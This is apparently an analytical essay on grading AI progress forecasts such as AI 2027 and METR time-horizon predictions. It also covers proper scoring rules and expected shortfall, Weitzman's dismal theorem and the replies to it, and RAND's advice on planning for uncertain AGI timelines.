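The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI is progressing at about 65% of the pace in the group's own scenario, AI 2027. If that pace continued, the scenario's move from coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff.

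The group got 65% by averaging over categories, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the group's published curve, because that curve contained an error.

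In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. It had also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmark scores in mid-2025. One of these predicted that the SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85%, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Some of the increase in the estimate may therefore come from dropping a prediction that was far off. The scenario also predicted that China would consolidate its AI projects in mid-2026, which the group thinks has not happened. Its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was roughly right.

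It is unclear how fast progress should have been if the underlying forecast was good. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. If so, Kokotajlo's forecast implied about a 50% chance of slower progress, and 75% of the scenario's pace is not very surprising. A single storyline also has no tails, so grading it can't show whether Kokotajlo's 80% interval was too narrow.

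### Which forecasters were closest?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Expecting the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in 6 to 18 months would have worked well.

Todd's own forecasts were more optimistic than most but still underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. So far, the results for three of his five formal forecasts are within his intervals, and the other two forecasts were much too low. He had often placed his forecasts halfway between the long-run trend and the faster trend seen since 2024, but progress stayed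 on the faster trend. He correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment.

Forecasts about mathematics missed by more. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey thought AI would not solve a problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians have not finished checking the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem or substantially help to solve one by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

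The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon have also been low. Todd reports that most people expected an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026, and AI reached it in April. In the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of the panel, the median expert forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but it had already reached 3.1 hours on 8 May. Even at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every 196.5 days, it would reach about 7 hours by the end of December. Some panellists probably answered before METR published its May estimate.

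### How the choice of questions changes the result

By contrast, most of the settled predictions on another list were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Five had been settled by September 2026, and only one, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The four that were too early included claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

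Both lists can be accurate. People remember confident predictions that something dramatic will happen by a stated year, and those predictions are often too early. Tournament organisers tend to choose benchmarks that AI can't yet solve but companies are trying hard to improve on, so rapid progress is more likely on them than on an average task. Steinhardt's contest would have looked much less one-sided if three of its four benchmarks had tested resistance to deceptive images.

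The measures can also be compromised. Sarma and colleagues note that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems, and that the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know this at the time. An analyst should therefore choose the questions before anyone knows the answers, include several kinds of outcome, and report every question that became impossible to resolve.

### Scoring a distribution

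A median can be close to the result even when the rest of the distribution is badly wrong. To score the whole distribution, statisticians use proper scoring rules, under which forecasters get the lowest expected penalty by reporting what they believe. The simplest is the log score:

log score = −ln f(y)

where y is the outcome and f(y) is the probability density that the forecaster gave it. For a yes-or-no event, f(y) is the probability given to what happened. If the MATH result is treated as such an event, the experts' 21.4% costs 1.54 and the superforecasters' 9.3% costs 2.38. The log score punishes false confidence severely, and a forecaster who gives zero to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. It gives no credit for a near miss, however.

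The quantile score assesses a single percentile. If q is the forecast of percentile α,

quantile score = α(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y < q

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% as the p95 for a benchmark score and the result is 50%. The penalty is 0.95 × 20 = 19. If the p95 had been 60%, the penalty would have been 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Forecasters can't gain by always naming a huge p95, because they get a small penalty whenever the result is lower.

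The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers all the percentiles at once:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no greater than x, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. It equals twice the quantile score averaged over all levels. For a forecast of a single value, it is simply the distance from the outcome.

For example, suppose one forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in exactly 2 years and a 50% chance of arriving in exactly 10, while another is certain it will arrive in 7. If it arrives after 4 years, the first has a CRPS of 2 years and the second has a CRPS of 3. If the first forecaster had also given some probability to "never", their CRPS would be infinite, because their cumulative probability would never reach 1 and the squared difference would add up over infinitely many years. An organiser who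 uses CRPS for arrival dates must therefore choose a last year, such as 2100.

A user who cares mainly about one tail can weight the score:

threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x)[F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² dx

Setting w to 1 for the first three years and 0 afterwards scores only the early tail. If AGI arrives after four years in the same example, the forecaster who warned of early arrival receives a penalty of 0.25 and the other receives none. If it arrives after one year, their penalties are 1.25 and 2, respectively. The organiser has to choose the weights in advance. They also have to score every outcome, extreme or not, because judging forecasters only after disasters would favour people who always predict disaster.

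### Scoring expected shortfall

No proper scoring rule exists for expected shortfall (ES) alone. An invented example shows why. One loss is certain to be 21, so its 95% ES is 21. Loss B, from the earlier comparison, has a 98% chance of being 1 and a 2% chance of being 51, and its 95% ES is also 21. Now suppose that a fair coin decides which of the two applies. The worst 5% of outcomes then consists of a 1% chance of losing 51 and a 4% chance of losing 21, so ES is

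(0.01 × 51 + 0.04 × 21) / 0.05 = 27

Any proper rule would make 21 the best answer for each loss separately. The expected penalty after the coin toss is the average of the two separate penalties, so 21 would still be the best answer, even though the true ES is now 27.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that ES can be scored jointly with value at risk (VaR). If v is the forecast of VaR, e is the forecast of ES and L is the loss, one such rule for positive values of e is

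penalty = ln(e) + [v + (L − v)⁺/(1 − α)] / e

The part in square brackets comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's minimisation formula. Its average is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that minimum is the true ES. The whole penalty is then lowest on average when e equals the true ES. The table applies this rule to loss B, assuming every forecaster gives the correct VaR of 1.

| Forecast of ES | Penalty if the loss is 1 | Penalty if the loss is 51 | Average penalty |
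|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (too low) | 2.5 | 93.4 | 4.31 |
| 21 (correct) | 3.1 | 50.7 | 4.04 |
| 51 (too high) | 4.0 | 23.6 | 4.34 |

The correct forecast scores better on average, but the forecast that is too low scores better whenever the loss is small, which happens in 98% of years. Over 20 independent years, the large loss has a 67% chance of never occurring, which would leave the forecaster who understated the tail with the better record. A joint score can therefore compare the forecasts in principle, but an insurer or government would need many years of loss data to rely on it.

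### How little a tail check can prove

A simpler check is to count how often outcomes fall in a forecaster's tail. If the 5% tail is correct, about one outcome in 20 should land there. But with 20 independent forecasts, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none does. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, you need 59 forecasts for a 5% tail and 299 for a 1% tail.

The check also often misses forecasters whose tails are too thin. Suppose an analyst rejects any forecaster with four or more breaches in 20 forecasts. This rule would reject a correct forecaster only 1.6% of the time, but a forecaster whose 5% tail is hit 15% of the time would still pass about two times in three.

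AI forecasts are not independent, which makes their tails even harder to check. If 20 forecasts fall into four groups of five, and all five in a group succeed or fail together, the chance of no breach rises from 36% to 81%, and any breaches come five at a time. The big misses on MATH and MMLU in 2022 both happened because language models improved faster than expected, so they count as less than two separate pieces of evidence. Adding more benchmarks that depend on the same models would lengthen the record without testing the tail much better.

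### Milestones, hindcasts and stress tests

Forecasters can make long-range forecasts easier to check by also publishing predictions for the years in between. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for forecasting powerful AI by early 2027, but says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted what should happen first. The post gives the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

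The AI Futures Project has published several such milestones. One is that if AI kept to the scenario's pace, its 80% time horizon would be about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Since the horizon was about 3 hours in April, it would have to double roughly every seven weeks. In its early 2026 review, the project had found the same measure slightly ahead of schedule. But when a predicted curve steepens over time, being on schedule early is little evidence that the steep part will happen.

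Hindcasting gives an analyst more forecasts to check without waiting, as in Farmer and Lafond's study of falling costs. The main limit for AI is the data, since METR's series is too short to test a method's forecasts 20 years ahead. An analyst can get more cases from other benchmarks. One reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the original paper. Forecasters who had considered that example would probably have given MATH a much longer upper tail.

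AI forecasting systems can also be used to hindcast. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, developers give their systems snapshots of old data and rerun past questions with different instructions. Human forecasters can't be tested this way because they can't forget what happened. Developers still have to make sure that the system did not learn the outcomes in training, or the test will make its forecasts look far more accurate than they are.

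A stress test examines a forecast by changing its assumptions. For a model of arrival dates, a tester could assume that investment stops for five years, that each new discovery is twice as hard, or that the starting time horizon is much lower. The tester could also pick an outcome the user fears, such as AGI within a year, and look for inputs that would produce it. If no plausible inputs do, the tester has to decide whether the outcome is impossible or the model leaves something out. These tests can reveal a missing tail, but they don't show how much probability it should have.

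Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of the forecasters do this work, as in climate modelling, because small teams build most of the influential AI forecasting models and outsiders have rarely tried to reproduce them. Lifland's habit of adjusting a model's output for unknown errors also has some support. His 2025 model gave December 2028 as the median date for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030, which he now thinks looks more accurate. This is only one case, and he is judging it before a superhuman coder has arrived.

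### When a forecast changes the outcome

Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts of AI progress can affect what they predict. Sarma and colleagues explain that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented people, which may speed up progress, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. Their main example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a regular rate. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its planning, and companies believed they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it.

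Publishing a forecast can change when AGI arrives, which makes the accuracy record harder to interpret. Suppose AGI would arrive in 10 years if nobody published a forecast, and a published forecast brings it forward by 0.3 years for every year the forecast is below 10. If someone publishes a forecast of 5 years, AGI arrives in 8.5. The forecast then looks wrong by 3.5 years, although it would have been wrong by 5 if it had not been published.

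Forecasts can also delay what they predict, as in Sempere's example of a warning that leads a government to act. If the AI Futures Project's current forecasts caused such a delay, nobody could score them directly, because they are conditional on no deliberate slowdown.

Other forecasters can also move their dates in response to a well-known forecast, and all their tails may then be wrong in the same direction.

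### What short-range accuracy shows about 2050

Forecasters are less accurate about events further in the future. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is good evidence that some people are better than others at predicting the next year. But 2050 is almost thirty times as far away as 300 days, and a forecast for that year depends on whether present trends last, which can barely be tested over 300 days.

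In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected this later, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in the two groups' accuracy. Someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmark scores are weak evidence of when AI will do all human work, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts can't settle the disagreement about when that will happen.

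The short-range record is better evidence for how wide long-range forecasts should be than for which way to shift them. Experienced forecasters gave very low probabilities to results that occurred within a year, and Steinhardt thinks most beginners make their 95% intervals too narrow. Errors in an estimated growth rate accumulate over time, so these forecasters should probably widen their forecasts for 2050 even more than those for next year. Forecasters who underestimated AI in 2025 have since seen the results, and some have already adjusted their forecasts, so shifting those forecasts again could make them too optimistic.

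New evidence can also count against an early tail much sooner than a late one. If Automated Coder arrived in December 2026, it would fall in the earliest 10% of all three forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August. Lifland's latest 10% starts in October 2070, so nobody can observe an outcome in it for more than forty years.

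## What can a decision-maker do when the tail cannot be estimated?

Even someone who knows the whole distribution of losses has to decide how much weight to give its tail. Take the invented loss B from the earlier comparison, which is 1 with a probability of 98% and 51 with a probability of 2%. Suppose a government can prepare at a cost of 1.5 and so halve whatever loss occurs.

| Measure | No preparation | Preparation |
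|---|---|---|
| Total loss in 98% of cases | 1 | 2 |
| Total loss in 2% of cases | 51 | 27 |
| Mean | 2 | 2.5 |
| 95% ES | 21 | 12 |

Preparation raises the average loss by 0.5 but lowers the expected shortfall (ES), the average loss in the worst 5% of outcomes, by 9. A government would therefore prepare if it minimised ES but not if it minimised the average loss.

A government that chooses by ES alone acts as if the large loss had a 40% chance instead of 2%, because that loss makes up two-fifths of the worst 5% of cases. It would pay up to 10.5 for the same preparation, even though at that price its total loss in 98% of cases would be 11 with the preparation and 1 without it. A government that minimises the mean loss would pay at most 1.

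The usual objection to ES is that it ignores everything outside the tail. If the large loss had a 5% chance, the 95% ES would be 51 whether the ordinary loss was 1 or 50. A government can avoid this by minimising a weighted average of the mean loss and ES. In the original example, preparation is worthwhile as long as ES gets more than about 5% of the weight. A forecast cannot determine the right weight, because it depends on how much average loss the government will accept for a less severe tail.

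These calculations depend on the 2% chance of the large loss. With the same costs, preparation lowers ES if that chance is above 0.2%, and lowers the mean if it is above 4%. A government therefore doesn't need an exact probability, but for a major AI accident it may not know whether the chance is 0.1% or 10%.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this kind of ignorance can make the expected loss infinite. His subject was climate change, but the mathematics is general. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, starts with future consumption C, measured so that consumption today is 1. Its logarithm is

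ln C = μ + sZ

where μ is the average, Z is a random shock with a standard deviation of 1, and s is the scale of the shocks. Nobody knows s, so scientists have to infer it from a limited number of observations. If Z is normal and s is known, disastrous falls in consumption are extremely rare. Averaging over the possible values of s turns the normal distribution into a Student t distribution, as in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecasts, and its tail shrinks much more slowly.

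Losses also matter more to people who have little left. In a standard economic model, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, someone who has lost 90% of their consumption values an extra dollar 100 times as much as before. As ln C falls, this value grows exponentially, but the probability of a fall that large shrinks only as a power of its size. The value eventually grows faster than the probability shrinks, so the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them makes the expected value finite, because a sample contains few or no extreme events.

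Weitzman called this the dismal theorem. Like the infinite mean wait under research feedback, the result comes from uncertainty about one input. Read literally, it implies that society should give up almost all its income to reduce the risk slightly. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, doubts that anyone would read it that way. He thinks the useful lesson is that averages from ordinary simulations can understate the value of precaution. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version.

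Weitzman listed runaway computer systems among about half a dozen catastrophes that might be comparable to climate change at their worst, though he found climate change more worrying. He worried less about asteroids because the probability of a collision is small and fairly well known. Astronomers know asteroids' orbits and how often large ones have hit the Earth. There is no such record for AI systems more capable than people, so AI is closer to his climate example than to asteroids.

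### How the answer depends on the value of survival

To get a finite answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption at which society dies. He derived it from λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of destruction. If λ is 100, society would give up about 1% of its consumption to remove a 0.01% risk. Estimates of λ for one person's life are around 100. For civilisation it is presumably much higher, but Weitzman admits that nobody knows by how much.

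With η = 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of destruction is

qλ / (1 + qλ)

The table applies this formula to Weitzman's example of 0.5% and to the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, which were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

| Probability of destruction | Share of consumption if λ = 100 | Share of consumption if λ = 1,000 |
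|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 28% | 79% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 3% | 75% | 97% |

These shares can't be used as budgets, because the formula puts the whole risk in one period, leaves out discounting, and assumes that the money would remove the risk completely. But they show how little is gained by replacing infinity with a finite number. The shares depend only on the product qλ, so a tenfold disagreement about the value of civilisation changes them slightly more than the eightfold disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts about the probability.

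### The replies to Weitzman

Pindyck replies that no loss can be infinitely bad. An extra unit of consumption may become enormously valuable as people approach starvation, but its value must stop rising beyond some level of loss. He compared a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of global warming that both give a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C is 0.7% under the thin-tailed distribution and 4.1% under the fat-tailed one. The table shows the expected value of an extra unit of consumption, calculated with his formulas, under which it would be 1 without warming.

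| The value stops rising once consumption has fallen by | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 91% | 12.7 | 12.8 |
| 95% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 99% | 13.0 | 63.1 |

The thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending when the limit is low, because it gives a higher probability to moderate warming, but the fat-tailed one justifies several times as much when the limit is high. Pindyck is right that a fat tail alone doesn't determine the policy. However, his calculation supports Weitzman's answer to this kind of reply, which is that a limit makes the result finite but dependent on the limit chosen. Moving the limit from 91% to 99% hardly changes the result with the thin tail but multiplies it by five with the fat tail.

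William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, objected that people don't place an infinite value on avoiding disaster. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's original assumptions, society would pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of destruction when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so their willingness to pay must be finite.

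Nordhaus also questioned whether real tails are fat enough to produce an infinite result. He looked at falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in about 1.1% of cases, often because of war or a collapse in commodity prices. Under his formula, the tail he found would produce an infinite result only if risk aversion (η) were above about 5, which is higher than economists normally observe. But for falls of more than 70%, the tail was fatter and an η of about 3.4 would be enough. That is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck describes as usual, so the data are less reassuring about the worst disasters.

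His most practical objection is that the theorem does not include policy choices. A decision-maker has to compare plans, and an outcome that is equally likely and equally bad under every plan does not affect the comparison. For example, if no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, their size would not affect the choice, even if the tail were very fat.

Other economists pointed out that an infinite value for the first unit of protection doesn't justify spending everything. Once society has set aside enough to guarantee some future consumption, the next unit is worth much less. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, accepts the mathematics but notes that it assumes society can pass on its savings with certainty. If the catastrophe can also destroy the savings, the value of protection can again be infinite.

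### Which replies apply to human extinction?

Several of these replies fail for extinction. Savings can't help if nobody survives to use them. Nordhaus's record of economic disasters can't include an extinction, and the countries in it could trade with others and receive aid. A physical limit on the cause doesn't help either. Nordhaus suggested that ice-core data put a limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, but Millner shows that any chance of zero consumption, however small, makes the loss infinite again if η is at least 1. Similarly, a ceiling on AI capability wouldn't help if AI could cause extinction below it.

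The argument that survival has a finite value does apply, whatever the shape of the tail, which is why Millner finds it the most convincing type of reply. It leaves the difficult ethical question of what that value should be. Millner also shows that society's total valuation can be unbounded even when every person's is bounded, because the total may depend mainly on the few people most averse to risk.

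A decision-maker can cap the loss at about 8 billion deaths by counting only people now alive. If extinction were the only possible loss, the 95% ES would be about 600 million deaths at an extinction probability of 0.38%, and 4.8 billion at 3%. Counting the future people who would otherwise have lived makes the loss much larger. Millner prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above a fixed level, and finds that it gives catastrophes less weight than the usual welfare functions do.

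Extinction also makes the debate about fat and thin tails less important. There is no worse loss to extrapolate to, so the decision depends on the probability of extinction, the value assigned to it, and how much a plan would reduce that probability. Nordhaus's point about policy therefore matters a lot for AI, because people who agree on the risk may still disagree about whether any government could lower it.

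Pindyck adds that money spent on avoiding one catastrophe is not available for avoiding others. If society would pay 10% of its income to avoid each of 12 catastrophes considered separately, it would need 120% of its income to avoid them all. A planner should therefore compare spending on AI risk with spending on pandemics and nuclear war, which could be just as urgent, instead of calculating a budget for AI risk alone.

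### Expected shortfall with a stated cap

The simplest practical option is to cap the loss, publish the cap and test how much the result changes with a different cap. In an invented example, the chance of a loss above x billion dollars is 5%/x for any x of at least 1, so the uncapped ES is infinite. With a cap of $1 trillion, the 95% ES is $7.9 billion. Raising the cap to $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, raises the ES to $12.5 billion, a difference a user could accept. But if the chance is 5%/√x instead, the same change in the cap raises the ES from $62 billion to $631 billion, so the result is determined by the choice of cap.

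Nordhaus describes a similar test that tracks changes in the decision instead of the loss. Suppose a city bans building within 100 metres of a fault, based on earthquakes that happen at least once a century. The planner repeats the analysis including thousand-year earthquakes, then ten-thousand-year ones. If the distance soon stops changing, the planner can leave out the remaining tail. If it keeps rising to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, there is no point at which the planner can safely leave out rarer earthquakes. An analyst could do the same with AI by raising the cap on losses until the preferred plan stops changing or it's clear that it won't.

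### Comparing plans across several models

When experts disagree about the distribution, an analyst can calculate the results of each plan under every model. The table does this for three models, in which the large loss from the original example has a probability of 0.1%, 2% or 10%. It also includes a small plan that costs 0.3 and reduces the large loss from 51 to 41 without affecting the ordinary loss.

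| Plan | 0.1% chance | 2% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | Mean 1.05, ES 2 | Mean 2, ES 21 | Mean 6, ES 51 |
| Small plan | Mean 1.34, ES 2.1 | Mean 2.1, ES 17.3 | Mean 5.3, ES 41.3 |
| Full preparation | Mean 2.03, ES 2.5 | Mean 2.5, ES 12 | Mean 4.5, ES 27 |

Without preparation, ES ranges from 2 to 51. Reporting this range is more honest than reporting any one of the three figures, but the government still needs a rule for choosing a plan.

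Worst-case analysis chooses the plan whose worst result across all the models is least bad. Economists developed such rules for cases where the probabilities are unknown, and Millner notes that many of them doubt whether expected utility is the right standard there. In this example, the rule selects full preparation whether the government looks at ES or the mean. Its weakness is that the choice depends entirely on the most pessimistic model. If the analyst drops the 10% model, the rule applied to the mean selects no preparation. For AI, someone can always propose a more pessimistic model, so most of the argument would be about which models to include.

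Robust decision-making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with a set of possible plans. The analyst simulates each plan under many combinations of assumptions, looks for the conditions in which it does badly, and changes it or adds a fallback. The aim is a plan that works tolerably well in most plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

The small plan is an example. Its mean is never the lowest in the table, but it is always within 0.8 of the lowest. The mean for full preparation is up to 0.98 above the lowest, and the mean for no preparation is up to 1.5 above. If the government can tolerate a mean 0.3 above the best available, the small plan is acceptable as long as the chance of the large loss is below about 7%. Experts who cannot agree on whether that chance is 0.1% or 2% might still agree that it is below 7%. They might also agree on what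 evidence would push it above that level, at which point the government could consider full preparation.

This seems the most useful of these approaches for AI policy, though it still requires the analyst to judge which futures to simulate and what counts as tolerable. It can't make a plan robust against extinction if none of the available plans reduces that risk. As with cross-impact simulations, the share of runs in which a plan fails is not necessarily the probability that it will fail.

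### RAND's advice on planning for AGI

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach in their 2026 review for RAND. They begin with the common argument that governments should plan for early AGI because preparing too little would be worse than preparing too much. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, dangerous systems could be in use without safeguards. If governments prepare early and AGI arrives in 2050, they will have built expertise and testing facilities sooner than necessary, but these would still be useful.

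They also give reasons not to rely too heavily on the argument from unequal costs. Badly designed rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and prevent useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Taken to an extreme, the argument could justify almost any spending on safety, much as the dismal theorem could.

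A decision-maker can separate policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives from those that depend on when it arrives. The first group includes technical expertise in government, independent testing of AI systems and forums for international coordination. In the second group, strict near-term safety requirements make sense mainly if AGI is close, and waiting to see how jobs change makes sense mainly if it isn't. Governments should state which assumption each of these policies depends on, so that they know when to reconsider it.

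Sarma and colleagues also recommend different timing for different kinds of policy:

- Security measures should respond to what AI can do before its release, since a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists. For these policies they advise governments to assume the earlier of the plausible dates.
- Support for research, training and computing infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, because stopping and restarting long projects is expensive.
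- Help for workers can respond to job losses and wages that governments can observe. But governments should set up retraining programmes and improve unemployment insurance in advance, because this takes years.

Assuming the earlier AGI date when planning for security is a limited form of worst-case analysis. It is reasonable for measures that impose little burden, such as testing. Using it to justify burdensome restrictions is open to an objection that Sarma and colleagues themselves raise, so a government should also consider what would be lost through a restriction if AGI came late.

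One proposal is for governments to agree in advance on observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, or the automation of more than half of AI research. The rapid rise in AI's share of research at Anthropic during 2026 suggests that such a trigger could go from remote to imminent between two annual reviews.

The same review warns against treating such indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a policy. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers designed to last for years, but no single event like these changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify in advance, and people often dispute what crossing it means. A sensible compromise would be for a trigger to require a policy review but not a particular response. A government could, for example, commit to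 reconsidering its plans within 30 days and to publishing its reasons if it changes nothing.

If the earliest forecasts are right, many of these preparations won't be ready in time. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to begin immediately and prioritize actions they can carry out quickly.

### What a usable forecast should publish

A planner can apply these methods only if forecasters publish enough detail. For a long-range AI forecast, that means:

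- The exact milestone and how someone will decide whether AI has reached it, because changes in wording can move the median by decades.
- The date of the forecast and of its newest data, because a forecast made before an important new model may already be out of date.
- Every condition, such as the absence of a deliberate slowdown, so that readers who doubt the condition can adjust the probabilities.
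- The p5, p10, p50 and p90, together with the chance that the milestone has not arrived by a stated year. The median hides both tails, and the mean may be infinite.
- The individual simulation runs or the whole curve, because each user has to attach their own losses to the dates before calculating ES.
- For any published ES, the loss it measures, who bears that loss, the level, the cap and the result with a much higher cap. Without these, nobody can tell whether the tail or the cap produced the number.
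- The result of each model as well as the combined forecast and the weights. A planner can then see whether the tail comes from all the models or only one.
- A sensitivity analysis of the main inputs, which shows funders where better evidence would narrow the forecast most.
- The model's output before and after the forecaster's adjustments, since readers may trust one more than the other.
- Predictions for the next 6 to 24 months, because these are the only parts that anyone can score soon.
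- The observations that would make the forecaster change the distribution, and by roughly how much, so that planners can choose triggers for their own reviews.
- The forecaster's funding and ties to AI companies, because those companies can gain from forecasts that attract investment or influence regulation.
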